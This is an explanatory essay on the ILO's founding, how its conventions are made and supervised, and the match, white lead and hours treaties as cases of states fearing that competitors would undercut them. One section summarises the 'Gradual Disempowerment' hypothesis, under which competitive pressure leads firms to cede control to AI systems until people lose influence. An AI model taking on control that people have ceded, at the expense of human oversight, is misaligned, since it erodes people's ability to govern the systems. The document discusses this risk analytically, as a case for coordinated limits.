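# International labour standards and the ILO: coordination against competitive erosion of protections, and what it implies for limits on delegating to AI

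## Why the ILO was founded and how its conventions work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that writes international rules on work, including hours, child labour, factory safety and trade unions. The governments that signed the Treaty of Versailles created it in June 1919, and it now has 187 member states. Its rules are either Conventions, which are treaties that bind only the states that formally accept them, or Recommendations, which are non-binding guidance. Delegates of governments, employers and workers deliberate and vote together on both, an arrangement the ILO calls tripartism.

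The founders gave their reason for creating such a body in the preamble to the labour part of the treaty, which the US State Department reprints in the Office of the Historian's *Organisation of labour*. They wrote that "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to other nations that want to improve their own. On this view, competition from countries with weaker protections limits what a country can give its own workers.

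### The reasoning behind the preamble

Suppose two countries, A and B, both export cotton cloth, and a bolt costs $10 to make in either country, with $6 going to wages and $4 to everything else. A then cuts the working day from twelve hours to ten and keeps daily pay the same. If workers weave no faster, wages per bolt rise to $7.20 ($6 × 12/10) and A's cloth now costs $11.20, while B's still costs $10. Buyers who care about price go to B, and some of the workers whom A's law was meant to help lose their jobs. If B had cut its hours too, cloth from both countries would cost $11.20 and neither would have lost buyers to the other.

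Without an agreement, country A's government may foresee the lost orders and never pass the law, which economists call regulatory chill. Or the two countries may take turns cutting protections in response to each other, which is a race to the bottom. Chill is much harder to observe, since nobody can count the laws that parliaments did not pass.

The example depends on its assumptions. Workers on a shorter day may well produce more per hour, A's cloth may be better, or A's currency may fall and make up the difference. Barbers in A don't compete with B at all. *Rules of the game* (2019), the ILO's handbook on standards, presents Conventions as a level playing field that removes the temptation to lower protections for the sake of trade, yet a page later it reports "little evidence" that countries which disregard labour standards are more competitive. Both statements can hold if governments fear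 a loss that mostly does not happen, but in that case a Convention mainly serves to reassure them. The founders also did not address in the preamble whether B would rather match A or keep selling the cheaper cloth.

### From Necker to Versailles

Jacques Necker, the Genevan banker who ran France's finances under Louis XVI, made the argument in 1788, before most factories existed. In *On the Importance of Religious Opinions*, he reasoned that a kingdom that abolished Sunday rest would gain an advantage over its neighbours only until they did the same. Necker was defending an existing custom and did not propose a treaty.

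Nineteenth-century reformers called for international labour laws before the ILO existed. 1914-1918-online's *International Labour Organization* (2020), an encyclopedia article by Anita Ziegerhofer, names two industrialists, the Welsh socialist Robert Owen and Daniel Legrand of Alsace, as probably the most influential of them. Between 1838 and 1859 Legrand sent memoranda to governments and parliaments in France, England, Russia and Switzerland, asking for national and international laws to protect workers. Manufacturers had a reason to take the lead, because an employer who wants to treat workers better has the most to fear from rivals who do not. The labour movement took up the cause in 1864, when the International Workingmen's Association began to call for an eight-hour day, an international minimum wage, and national and international labour inspection.

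Governments moved more slowly, and a conference in Berlin in 1890 produced only resolutions. In 1900 reformers founded the International Association for Labour Legislation, which opened a permanent office in Basel the next year. Its work led to two treaties in 1906, one banning white phosphorus in matches and the other banning night work for women. Nearly all of this work stopped when the First World War began.

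The effort to set international labour standards restarted largely because of fear of revolution. In January 1919 the Paris Peace Conference appointed a fifteen-member labour commission under Samuel Gompers, the American union leader. The commission finished in 35 sessions between 1 February and 24 March, and 1914-1918-online attributes the pace to events in Hungary and Bavaria, where revolutionaries were trying to set up soviet republics. Among the major powers, Britain pushed especially hard, mainly because it was a leading industrial nation, so trade was a concern for some too.

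The preamble reflects this mixture, with competition listed third. The founders began with peace, which they held could last only if it rested on social justice. They then cited the "injustice, hardship and privation" of existing working conditions, both as a wrong and as a source of unrest that endangered the world. A reader who believes that trade has never lowered labour standards could still accept those two reasons for having an ILO. Judging by the dates, they probably did more to get it founded than concern about competition did.

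The competition argument had implications for membership, because a common standard does little for countries that compete with a major exporter outside it. The Allies at first left Germany out. In May 1919 the German delegation protested that under the Allied plan governments would decide the interests of workers, and it asked for a conference of trade unions at Versailles. The Allies refused, answering that Germany's own draft gave labour no representation. But when the first International Labour Conference met in Washington that October, the delegates voted unanimously to admit Germany and Austria, although neither yet belonged to the League of Nations.

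### How the ILO makes a Convention

The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, starts the process by putting a subject on the agenda of the annual Conference. It has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. The secretariat, the International Labour Office, then compares the law and practice of the member states and sends its report, with a questionnaire, to governments, employers and unions. The Conference discusses the proposed conclusions at one session. The Office drafts a text from the result and collects comments again, and the Conference debates, amends and votes on the text at its next session.

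The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives each state four delegates to the Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. If a state sends only one of its two non-government delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote. Adopting a Convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments hold half the votes and the other two groups a quarter each, so even unanimous governments need the support of a third of the remaining delegates. A united employers' group cannot block a Convention by itself, but if it votes against one, supporters need eight ninths of the other delegates' votes.

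After the vote, every member state, including those that voted against the new Convention, must submit it to the competent national authority, normally parliament, within twelve months. Parliament is free to reject it. The Governing Body can later ask a state what has prevented it from accepting the Convention, and the state must answer, but it has no further obligation.

A Convention becomes binding on a state when the state ratifies it, or formally accepts the treaty. The ILO does not allow reservations, so a state cannot ratify a Convention and exempt itself from particular articles. Many Conventions instead contain flexibility clauses, which let a government exclude certain categories of workers, apply only some parts of the text, or begin with a lower standard, usually on condition that it declares the exception. These clauses bring in poorer countries that would otherwise not ratify,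 but they also let a competitor keep some of its cost advantage after ratifying. The drafters of each Convention have to weigh wider ratification against that remaining advantage.

A Convention normally enters into force twelve months after two states have ratified it, and for each later state twelve months after that state ratifies. The two-state threshold is so low that a Convention on textile mills could be in force between two countries that have no mills, while neither A nor B is bound by it.

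Since 1919 the ILO has adopted 192 Conventions, 6 Protocols (which add to earlier Conventions) and 209 Recommendations, according to the International Court of Justice's opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (May 2026). The Conference added a 193rd Convention, on platform work, in June 2026. These totals include instruments no longer in effect. According to the ILO's *Normative Webinar* (2025), the Conference has abrogated or withdrawn 16 instruments on the advice of a review group set up in 2015, and the group has proposed the same for 30 more.

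ILO conventions have received more than 8,000 ratifications, or over forty per member state, but these are very unevenly spread. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* gives 157 ratifications for Convention No. 87 on freedom of association. Convention No. 158 of 1982 on dismissal, which includes a part on workers who lose their jobs for technological reasons, has 37. New ratifications arrive at about one a week. The ILO attributed 32 ratifications between October 2024 and mid-December 2025, which it put at half the total, to its own promotion campaigns. Nine states registered another 13 at the Conference of June 2026, as eTrade for all (2026) reported.

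### Reports and expert review

A state that has ratified a Convention must report on what it has done to apply it. The ILO's constitution calls for a report every year, but that became unworkable with so many Conventions in force, so states have instead reported every three years on the most important Conventions and every six on the rest. Governments must send copies to their employers' and workers' organisations, which can write to the ILO themselves. This is the most useful part of the procedure, because a union has a strong incentive to report failures that a labour ministry has little reason to disclose.

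The ILO is changing how states report on Conventions. No regular reports are due in 2026, a transitional year, although first reports and specially requested ones still are (ILO, *The Future of Reporting*, 2026). From 2027, states will report by theme, in fifteen groups, every three, four or six years. Mexico will file three thematic reports in 2027, when it would have reported on 23 Conventions under the old schedule.

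The reports go to the Committee of Experts, which dates from 1926. Its members are twenty jurists whom the Governing Body appoints in their personal capacity. The committee publishes "observations" on serious problems and sends "direct requests" on technical ones straight to the government. A second committee, made up of government, employer and worker delegates at the annual Conference, then picks some of the observations and asks the governments concerned to explain themselves in public. In June 2026 it examined 23 cases and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar.

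Since 1964 the committee of experts has recorded over 3,000 cases in which a government changed its law or practice after the committee's comments. The committee keeps this tally itself, and the tally cannot show how many of those governments would have acted anyway.

### The 2026 opinion on the right to strike

The experts' findings are not binding, but are meant to guide national authorities through what the ILO's *Glossary* calls their "persuasive value". The ILO's longest dispute was over how much weight the findings carry. Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, gives workers' organisations the right to organise their activities, but does not contain the word "strike". By 1992 the experts had concluded that it nevertheless covered strikes. Employers' delegates had disputed this since 1989, and denied that the experts had any authority to interpret the treaty. In 2012 the employers refused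 to discuss any case that touched on strikes. The two sides could not agree on a list of cases, so the Conference committee examined no cases of non-compliance that year.

In November 2023 the Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. On 21 May 2026 the Court answered, by ten votes to four, that it does. The Court relied mainly on the text, finding that a strike falls within the ordinary meaning of "activities" and that nothing in the Convention excludes it. It also found support in the two UN human rights covenants, to which most parties to the Convention also belong. It found the drafting papers of 1947 and 1948 inconclusive.

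The International Court of Justice used the findings of the ILO's supervisory bodies to confirm a result it had already reached. It held that it may give these findings "great weight" but is "in no way obliged" to follow them. The ruling is a smaller victory for the ILO's Committee of Experts than the vote suggests. In their original request, the workers had also asked whether the Committee was competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and to define its limits. The Governing Body left that question out of its final resolution, and the Court declined to restore it. The Court also left open the content, scope and conditions of the right, which are what most actual disputes are about.

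The opinion is not binding, as Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) noted, though the ILO's constitution sends disputes over interpretation to the Court "for decision". A government that restricts strikes faces no new penalty, but it will find it harder to argue that the experts invented the right.

### Complaints, and what the ILO cannot do

Two further procedures apply when a state breaks a Convention it has ratified. Any employers' or workers' association can make a "representation". A Greek civil servants' federation did so after a 1994 law split up the national labour inspectorate. A committee of the Governing Body agreed with the federation, and in 1998 Greece put the inspectorate back under central control. The more serious procedure is a "complaint", which can come from another state that has ratified the same Convention, a Conference delegate or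 the Governing Body itself. It may lead to a Commission of Inquiry with three independent members. By 2019, a century after its founding, the ILO had set up only 13 of these, fewer than one would expect if rival states policed one another.

Neither procedure applies to a state that has not ratified the Convention in question. The exception is freedom of association, on which a special committee has heard complaints against any member state since 1951. The committee had examined more than 3,300 cases by 2019.

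If a state ignores a Commission of Inquiry, the ILO has almost no way left to make it comply. It cannot fine a government, strike down a law or stop a shipment of goods. The founders had wanted stronger enforcement. Under the 1919 text, the international court of the day could name "measures of an economic character" that other governments might take against a state that failed to comply. Under Article 33 of the present constitution, the Governing Body may only recommend to the Conference whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient", which it first did in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar. The constitution does spell out one penalty, loss of the vote, but it applies to states that are two years behind with their dues.

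Exposing violations sometimes helps. After Poland banned the Solidarity trade union under martial law, an ILO Commission of Inquiry found grave violations, and Lech Wałęsa later said the commission had played a significant part in the country's return to democracy. But Solidarity regained legal recognition only in 1989, seven years after the complaint, when the Polish government had more pressing problems than the ILO.

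A state can also leave a Convention lawfully, which is called denunciation. The closing articles of most Conventions let a state give notice during one year in every ten, and a state that doesn't do so stays bound for another ten. The Minimum Age Convention of 1973 (No. 138) came into force in June 1976, so its current window runs from June 2026 to June 2027. Leaving the ILO doesn't end a state's obligations under the Conventions it has ratified. These rules give country A some assurance that, once B has ratified, B cannot lawfully withdraw whenever it likes, although B can still break the Convention and accept the criticism.

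### The same argument about AI

Writers on AI now make a similar case about delegation, which means letting AI systems do work or make decisions that people used to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI systems make business decisions better and faster, companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to companies that hand over more control. AI systems can be copied for the price of computing power and do not tire. Labour law widens the gap because employers must pay minimum wages, social contributions and the cost of a safe workplace for people, but have few equivalent costs for AI systems. If so, much of what the ILO has won since 1919 also makes people more expensive relative to machines.

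Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to states. Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and votes. A state that lives mainly off taxes on AI profits has much less reason to do so. Under this hypothesis, called gradual disempowerment, people would lose influence step by step in the economy, government and culture, without any AI system having seized power. The hypothesis is based on argument rather than measurement, and it relies on AI outcompeting people at nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right about the pressure, a firm or country that alone keeps people in charge is in the same position as country A with its ten-hour day. That suggests trying the remedy of 1919, which was to agree on a common limit so that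 nobody would be put at a disadvantage by acting first. Whether a body like the ILO could make such a limit hold depends on how well the remedy worked for labour, and on whether competition over AI is similar enough to competition over cloth for that experience to be a useful guide.

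## The bans on white phosphorus matches and white lead paint

Two early treaties each tried to remove a poison from a trade. The first, signed at Berne in 1906 and taken up by the ILO in 1919, dealt with white phosphorus in matches. The second was a 1921 ILO Convention on white lead in paint. Nearly every large industrial country eventually joined the match treaty, and the United States got the same result with a tax. The paint Convention has more parties, but Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States have not joined it, and Americans kept using lead paint in their homes until the 1970s.

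### Why match makers used white phosphorus

A match tipped with white phosphorus lights on any rough surface. From the 1850s customers could also buy safety matches, which use harmless red phosphorus but light only on a strip on the box. The London firm Bryant & May set up its factory to make safety matches. *Match-making in Britain from 1827 to 1910* (Lehmann, 2017) describes how the British public kept buying white phosphorus matches because they were more convenient, and how by 1880 the firm was one of the largest makers of them.

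The workers who mixed, dipped and packed these matches breathed phosphorus fumes all day. Some developed phosphorus necrosis, which they called "phossy jaw". It usually began with toothache. The gums then swelled, teeth fell out and the jawbone died. Surgeons often had to cut out part or all of the jawbone. Fischer puts mortality as high as 40% and says the first symptoms appeared about five years after a worker started, by which time many had left the factory.

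Employers could therefore deny the problem, and American manufacturers claimed that serious cases had stopped twenty years earlier. In 1909 the economist John B. Andrews, working with government agents, investigated 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found records of more than 100 cases, some from that same year. His report, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910), showed that 65% of the 3,591 workers, and 95% of the women among them, were exposed to the fumes.

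A safe match that struck anywhere already existed by then. The French state owned the country's match industry, so it had to pay for the workers' illness out of its own profits. It had experts look for a substitute, and they found sesquisulphide of phosphorus, which isn't poisonous. France banned white phosphorus in 1897.

The new match cost slightly more. The president of one American company put the difference at under 5%, less than half the 12% penalty on country A's cloth. His company had sold thousands of boxes of safe matches around 1905, but the public knew nothing of the danger and the company gave them up. Andrews concluded that competition was too strong for any manufacturer to switch alone. The Salvation Army had a similar experience in London, where it opened a factory in 1891 to make matches with red phosphorus in better working conditions. According to *Social impact of the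 Match Industry*, the factory closed for a time in 1894, and a commercial firm took it over in 1901.

But some companies and countries did switch alone. Bryant & May stopped using white phosphorus in 1901, nine years before British law required it. Finland banned it in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, before a safe strike-anywhere match existed. Switzerland passed a ban in the 1870s that did not last, then another in 1898, a year after France. The Netherlands followed in 1901. The fear of losing trade was strongest where exports mattered most. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would do the same. Sweden banned the sale of these matches at home but let its factories make them for export. These records show what manufacturers and governments feared, but nobody seems to have measured how much trade a country lost by going first.

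### The Berne treaty

The International Association for Labour Legislation, a reformers' body in Basel, got governments to meet at Berne in 1905. Their delegates drafted a ban that depended on the assent of Japan and every power at the conference, according to a question to the Home Secretary in Hansard (1905), the official record of British parliamentary debates. This condition would have protected each country from being undercut by the others, but it also let any one of them stop the ban, and Britain abstained.

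The governments dropped the condition the next year. On 26 September 1906, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a treaty that did not depend on other countries joining. At least four of the seven had already banned white phosphorus at home. The text, printed in the UK Government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), required each party to prohibit the manufacture, importation and sale of matches containing white phosphorus. Governments also had to send one another their laws and reports on how they applied them, but the treaty created no inspectors or penalties.

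Eight other countries at the conference, including Britain, did not sign. The Home Office explained Britain's decision in a memorandum to Parliament that December. Lord Lytton, who wanted Britain to join, went through the memorandum's arguments in the House of Lords the following April (Hansard, 1907). The main argument was that Britain already had strict factory rules, dating from 1900, which the government believed had nearly ended the disease. The Home Office also expected extra work for customs officers, more expensive matches and delays to other social legislation.

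Britain would sign only if every other country that exported white phosphorus matches did so too. Competition from non-signatories was behind this condition, though Lytton did not include it among the objections he listed. He thought the offer worthless, since everyone knew that the US Constitution prevented the federal government from binding the states to such a treaty. Lord Beauchamp, replying for the government, defended the factory rules and pointed out that Sweden, Spain, Portugal, Belgium and Austria-Hungary had not signed either. He did not mention competition. So the fear of being undercut shaped Britain's official position, though the government may have cared more about avoiding a new law.

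British manufacturers were worried about foreign matches. In March 1908 Herbert Gladstone, the Home Secretary, confirmed to the Commons that Norway and Sweden banned the sale of white phosphorus matches but not their manufacture for export (Hansard (1908)). He did not think British makers were ready to give up the material. By December they had all offered to do so, provided that Parliament also banned imports. Beauchamp told the Lords that Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes in 1907, of which 4 million were not safety matches, and that most of those probably contained white phosphorus (Hansard (1908)).

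Patents were the other obstacle. A ban would have favoured the two or three British firms that controlled the rights to safe processes. Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill* records Gladstone telling the Commons that the owners had agreed to let their rivals use the patents for a nominal fee. The bill also gave the government power to enforce reasonable terms. One Conservative MP, the Earl of Ronaldshay, still predicted that the manufacturers would form a trust and raise prices. He also saw no material benefit in joining the treaty and supposed that doing so was a matter of sentiment.

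Parliament passed the *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* on 21 December, and Britain acceded to the treaty a week later. Its original condition for joining was still unmet, because the United States, Japan, Sweden, Norway, Belgium and Austria-Hungary remained outside. Britain had found that it could protect its manufacturers at home without other countries' consent by closing its own market to white phosphorus matches.

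### How the import ban worked

Suppose ten countries have match markets of equal size, and a factory saves 5% by using white phosphorus. Without a treaty, the factory has this advantage in all ten markets. If six of the countries join a treaty like the one signed at Berne, a factory outside the six has the advantage only in the other four. To sell to the six, it has to make safe matches, and running both processes may cost more than using white phosphorus saves. Manufacturers inside the six no longer lose customers at home to cheaper poisonous matches, although they can still lose export orders in the four.

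Each new member therefore made staying out less profitable, but the protection was weakest for countries that exported a lot to non-members. A ban on manufacture alone would have done much less, because it would have left members open to imports from Sweden, whose factories could have sold more as other countries stopped making the cheap match.

The order in which states joined roughly fits this account. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* shows that the treaty took effect on 1 January 1912 for six of the original seven states, Italy having ratified late. States that acceded afterwards had five years to prepare, so Britain was not bound until December 1913, although its own law had stopped manufacture in 1910. Norway acceded in July 1914, Sweden in 1920 and Belgium only in 1922, even though Belgian manufacturers had been among the first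 to ask for a common rule.

The ILO's first Conference, in October 1919, recommended that all members join the white phosphorus treaty. India acceded on 30 December, Japan in October 1921 and China in December 1923. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) counted 13 countries that had followed the recommendation and credited it with giving the treaty "a great fillip". The ILO probably did help, particularly with India, which acceded so soon afterwards. But the war had interrupted diplomacy for years, and several of the 13, such as Poland and Czechoslovakia, were new states that could not have joined earlier. By 1919 Britain and the United States had also closed their markets to white phosphorus matches, so exporters had less to lose by giving them up.

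### The American match tax

The United States never joined the treaty, but its states had a similar problem with one another. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, found that nearly all the interested parties favoured abolition. No state wanted to act first for fear of driving its match factories elsewhere, and the federal government had no power to regulate business within a state. Foreign competition mattered little. American factories made $5.6 million worth of matches in 1905, while in 1908 exports were only about $68,000 and imports $221,000.

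Congress did have the power to tax. The American Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reform-minded economists whose secretary was Andrews, drafted a bill to tax white phosphorus matches so heavily that nobody would make them. The Diamond Match Company, the country's largest match maker, owned the American patent on the safe process. According to Moss, a leader of the association recalled that Diamond began to help only after the reformers had documented the disease among its workers. The company had denied having any cases, and its dentist had apparently overlooked them to keep his job.

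Diamond first offered licences to its smaller rivals. Their representative told a congressional hearing that they had accepted "through fear of impending legislation". A ban that forced every manufacturer to license Diamond's patent would have given the largest firm power over all the others, and this threatened to defeat the bill. The reformers got Diamond to hand the patent to trustees, President Taft asked the company to give it up altogether, and in January 1911 Diamond surrendered it, allowing any manufacturer to use the safe process for free.

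The law passed on 9 April 1912 and set the tax at two cents per hundred matches (U.S. Congress, 1912). This added ten to twenty cents to a box of 500 to 1,000 matches, which sold for about five cents. Switching to the safe process added at most a quarter of a cent. The tax began in July 1913, and American factories stopped making white phosphorus matches. The same law banned imports of them from January 1913 and exports from January 1914, which closed off the export trade that Sweden had kept for itself.

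Moss also notes that workers' compensation did spread state by state, with forty states passing laws between 1911 and 1920 despite the same rivalry for industry. Injured workers could already sue their employers in every state, so a compensation law replaced an existing cost rather than adding an entirely new one. This suggests that states objected to the extra cost of a law, not to labour protections as such. Taxation was not a general way round the problem, however, because in 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax meant to discourage child labour.

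### The White Lead Convention

White lead was harder to give up. Until the nineteenth century it was the only reliable white pigment, and painters also mixed it into other colours because it made paint dry faster and last longer. It poisoned the people who made it and the painters who used it, causing convulsions, paralysis and kidney damage. Chemists offered zinc white as a substitute from the 1840s, but it was expensive and covered surfaces badly.

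France passed a law against lead paint in 1909, and after the First World War it joined Belgium and Italy in pressing for an international ban through the ILO. Spain and the English- and German-speaking countries resisted, according to Fahrni's (2023) review of Judith Rainhorn's history of white lead in France, *Blanc de plomb. Histoire d'un poison légal*. Spain, Australia and the United States were important producers of lead.

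The International Labour Organisation's *Convention (No.13) concerning the Use of White Lead in Painting* (1921) was a compromise. It prohibited white lead only for painting the inside of buildings. Governments could still allow it in railway stations and industrial establishments if they thought it necessary, after consulting employers and workers. Artistic painting and fine lining were exempt, as were pigments with no more than 2% lead. Painters could keep using white lead on the outside of buildings under safety rules, but the Convention barred all women, and boys under eighteen, from industrial painting with lead. The main prohibition did not apply until November 1927, six years after the Conference closed.

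The Convention also did not ban manufacture, import and sale, as the Berne treaty did. A state could ratify it and still produce white lead, export it and sell it in shops. Enforcement therefore depended on what painters did inside individual buildings. A lead-producing state that stayed out lost only whatever sales it would have made in countries that applied the rule.

In August 1925 the British Home Secretary could name only four countries that had ratified and acted on the Convention: Austria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Sweden (Hansard's *Lead Paint Convention*). France and Belgium ratified in 1926. Italy, which had helped lead the campaign, did not ratify until 1952. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the use of white lead in painting* now lists about sixty parties, against 48 for the match treaty, but more than twenty are former French territories that took over France's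 obligations at independence. Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States are not listed, though all except the United States joined the match treaty.

American producers resisted the Convention and also promoted white lead paint. *'Cater to the children'* describes the campaign that the Lead Industries Association and its members ran from the 1920s, which included advertisements aimed at children. The industry adopted a voluntary limit only in the 1950s, when some cities and other local authorities began to ban lead paint. Congress passed a lead poisoning law in 1971, and *Lead regulation in history* (2016) dates the full ban to 1978, 57 years after the Convention. Britain had a weaker bill to protect painters in 1925. The European Economic Community, which Britain had joined by then, banned white lead paint in 1989.

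Ratification did not guarantee a quick end to the poisoning either, because lead paint can stay on a wall for generations, whereas matches are used up within months of being sold. In the late twentieth century, French doctors were still finding lead poisoning in children, mostly from migrant families, who had swallowed flakes of old paint in neglected flats around Paris.

A better pigment did much of what the Convention was meant to do. *How a Norwegian chemist defeated lead paint*, in Works in Progress, credits titanium dioxide. The chemist, Peder Farup, developed the pigment in 1910, and a factory began mass-producing it in 1916. The early product was gritty and off-white, but French, German and Czechoslovak laboratories improved it between 1920 and the 1940s. It covers well, so painters needed less of it. America's National Lead Company bought the Norwegian manufacturer in 1927, giving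 a leading lead firm part of the business that would replace lead. Titanium white was already replacing white lead by the time of the American and European bans.

### What made the match ban easier

The availability of a good substitute helps explain why the match treaty did better than the paint treaty, whereas the type of hazard does not, since both dealt with a single, well-understood poison. Before the French discovery of a substitute for white phosphorus, only a few small countries, including Finland, Denmark and Switzerland, had banned white phosphorus matches, and they had to make do with safety matches. Within ten years of the discovery, France and the Netherlands had passed bans, Switzerland had passed a second one, and seven states had signed a treaty. When the ILO acted on paint, titanium white had been in production for five years and was not yet good enough to replace white lead.

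A cheap substitute was not enough, though. British and American manufacturers knew of the safe match for about a decade before most of them adopted it. In Britain they agreed to a ban once the government promised to stop imports and the patent owners agreed to share their rights. In the United States the law had to cover every state, and Diamond had to give up its patent. Without those changes, a firm that switched would still have faced cheaper competitors or had to pay a rival to use the patent.

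The small number of producers also helped. Britain had ten factories using white phosphorus in 1908 and the United States had sixteen match factories in all, so governments could negotiate with the whole industry. Small numbers can also make opposition easier, as the American lead companies showed. It probably mattered more that match makers could stay in business after the ban. They needed no expensive new equipment and sold nearly the same product to the same customers, while lead mines had no safe version of lead to sell.

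That difference makes white lead a poor test of the ILO's founding argument. House painting is local, so a painter in Lyon who gives up lead does not lose work to one in Liverpool. Governments that refused to ratify therefore had little reason to fear that foreign painters would undercut their own. Some of these governments had lead producers who stood to lose sales whether or not other countries joined. Wider ratification would increase those losses, so a promise that others would follow could not make up for them.

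A chemist can detect white phosphorus in a finished match. American customs rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require imported matches to come with a certificate from an official of the exporting country's government who has analysed them. Customs officers do not have to visit the factory, but they must trust the certificate or repeat the test. A chemist can also measure lead in a tin of paint, so the same method could have been used to enforce a ban on imports and sales if the 1921 Convention had included one. No such test exists for working hours, because cloth from a ten-hour day is identical to cloth from a twelve-hour one.

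## The 1919 Hours of Work Convention and the eight-hour day

Working hours were first on the agenda when the ILO's Conference met in Washington in October 1919. The Treaty of Versailles had named an eight-hour day or a 48-hour week as the standard to aim at, and on 28 November the delegates adopted Convention No. 1, which set both limits for industry. Around the same time, most industrial countries cut their working week to about 48 hours, but few of them ratified the Convention. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States never did, and France and Italy ratified only on condition that other countries did.

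### What the Convention required

The ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* applied to mines, factories, construction and land transport. Each government drew the line between industry and commerce or farming, and the ILO left seafarers to a separate conference. The convention exempted family businesses, managers, supervisors and people in confidential posts.

The exceptions took up far more space than the rule. Workers with a short Saturday could work up to nine hours on other days. Shift workers could exceed both limits as long as their hours averaged no more than eight a day and 48 a week over three weeks. For processes that had to run day and night, the limit was an average of 56 hours a week, or seven eight-hour shifts. Employers could also exceed the limits after an accident or for urgent repairs. Governments could permit overtime when there was unusual pressure of work,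 at no less than one and a quarter times normal pay. They had to consult employers and unions and fix a maximum for the extra hours, but the Convention put no ceiling on that maximum. A government that interpreted "unusual pressure" broadly could therefore ratify the Convention and still let its factories work well beyond 48 hours a week.

Some countries got easier terms because the Versailles treaty required the Conference to make allowances for countries with less developed industry. The Convention allowed Japan a 57-hour week, or 60 hours in raw silk, but limited its underground miners and younger workers to 48. India had to adopt a 60-hour week in mines, some railway work and the factories its laws already covered. China, Persia and Siam had no obligations until a later Conference considered their case. Greece and Romania had to meet the full standard but got up to three extra years.

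These terms made it easier for poorer countries to join, although Japan still did not ratify the Convention. They also left a large gap between competitors. The Convention allowed a Japanese cotton mill to work its adult employees 19% longer than a British one, and an Indian mill 25% longer.

A few employers opposed any treaty. Ishii (2017), in *ILO における国際社会政策の歴史*, a Japanese history of social policy at the ILO, reports that one proposed a non-binding Recommendation instead, which the commission on hours rejected by 13 votes to 2. Parsons, the Canadian employers' delegate, supported the proposal, arguing that a federal country would have trouble turning a Convention into law. A Belgian government delegate answered that employers who feared being bound should remember that every parliament would get to consider the text.

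### Governments that waited for their competitors

The Convention came into force in June 1921, when Romania joined Greece in ratifying it. By June 1924 only Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and India had also ratified it, and three of the five ratifying countries had special terms. That month the British Minister of Labour gave Parliament a survey of the other countries (Hansard, 1924).

Several governments held back partly because their competitors had not ratified. The Dutch parliament had approved ratification but left the timing to the Crown, which would act once it was certain that enough of the competitors the Netherlands feared would ratify too. Belgium thought the great powers it competed with in the world market should ratify first. Finland noted that Sweden and other close competitors had not ratified, though it also found some of the rules hard to apply to Finnish industry. Other governments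 had reasons that had little to do with trade. Swiss voters had approved the country's own eight-hour laws in a 1920 referendum, and the government did not believe they would accept changes so soon. Cuba would have had to exempt its raw sugar mills, and Canada regarded hours as a matter for its provinces.

Four governments tried to avoid the problem through conditional ratification, which takes effect only once other states have ratified. The conditions delayed the obligations without changing them. A government could commit itself publicly without the risk that only its factories would be on short hours. In March 1938 another minister listed 18 full ratifications and the four conditional ones, with the terms each government had set (Hansard, 1938).

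| Country | Takes effect once these have ratified | Position in March 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Germany and Britain | Neither had ratified |
| Italy | Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland | Belgium had; France only conditionally |
| Austria | The main European industrial states in the ILO, and neighbours with which it had economic relations | Belgium and Czechoslovakia had; France and Italy only conditionally |
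| Latvia | Any three "States of chief industrial importance" | Belgium, Canada and India had |

France was waiting for Britain and Germany to ratify. Italy was waiting for both of them and for France. Austria was waiting for the large industrial states and its own neighbours, and Italy was both. If Britain and Germany had ratified, France would have been bound automatically, and Italy would then have needed only Switzerland. But the Swiss government was holding back because it worried about its own voters, not because it was waiting for other countries, and this could keep out Italy and, through Italy, Austria.

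No two of the four countries that ratified conditionally were waiting for each other, so their conditions alone did not create a deadlock. Britain, Germany and Switzerland blocked them by not ratifying, even conditionally. Conditional ratification could reassure governments that wanted to join, but it did nothing to bring in unwilling ones. By 1938 France's condition had no chance of being met, because Germany had left the ILO under the Nazis. Austria's condition became meaningless nine days after the minister's answer, when Germany annexed the country.

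Latvia's condition had probably been met. The Versailles treaty reserved eight seats on the ILO's Governing Body for the states of chief industrial importance, which the Council of the League of Nations named in 1922 as Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy and Japan. Three of these ratified: India in 1921, Belgium in 1926 and Canada in March 1935. It is uncertain whether all three still held their seats by then, since the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the ILO in 1934 and both had strong claims to one. The minister still listed Latvia's ratification as conditional.

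Even if the condition was met, it gave Latvia very little protection. India had accepted a 60-hour week. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down the federal law on hours, ruling that the subject belonged to the provinces, much as Parsons had warned. Only Belgium was both bound to the 48-hour week and able to enforce it across the country. A government that wants protection from competition needs to know what its competitors will do, which it can't learn by counting ratifications.

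The Hours Convention also had no import ban like the one in the match treaty, and customs officers could not have enforced one. A country that stayed out could go on selling to the members as before.

### Why Britain refused

Britain's refusal to ratify mattered more than most because France, Italy and Austria had made their own ratifications conditional on Britain's. It was also a surprise, because Britain's government, employer and union delegates in Washington had all supported the Convention, which the Conference adopted by 82 votes to 2. Tom Shaw, who represented the British unions on the hours commission, had chaired it. But in July 1921 the government told the ILO that it would not ratify. George Barnes, who had represented the government in Washington, told MPs that it was morally obliged to ratify.

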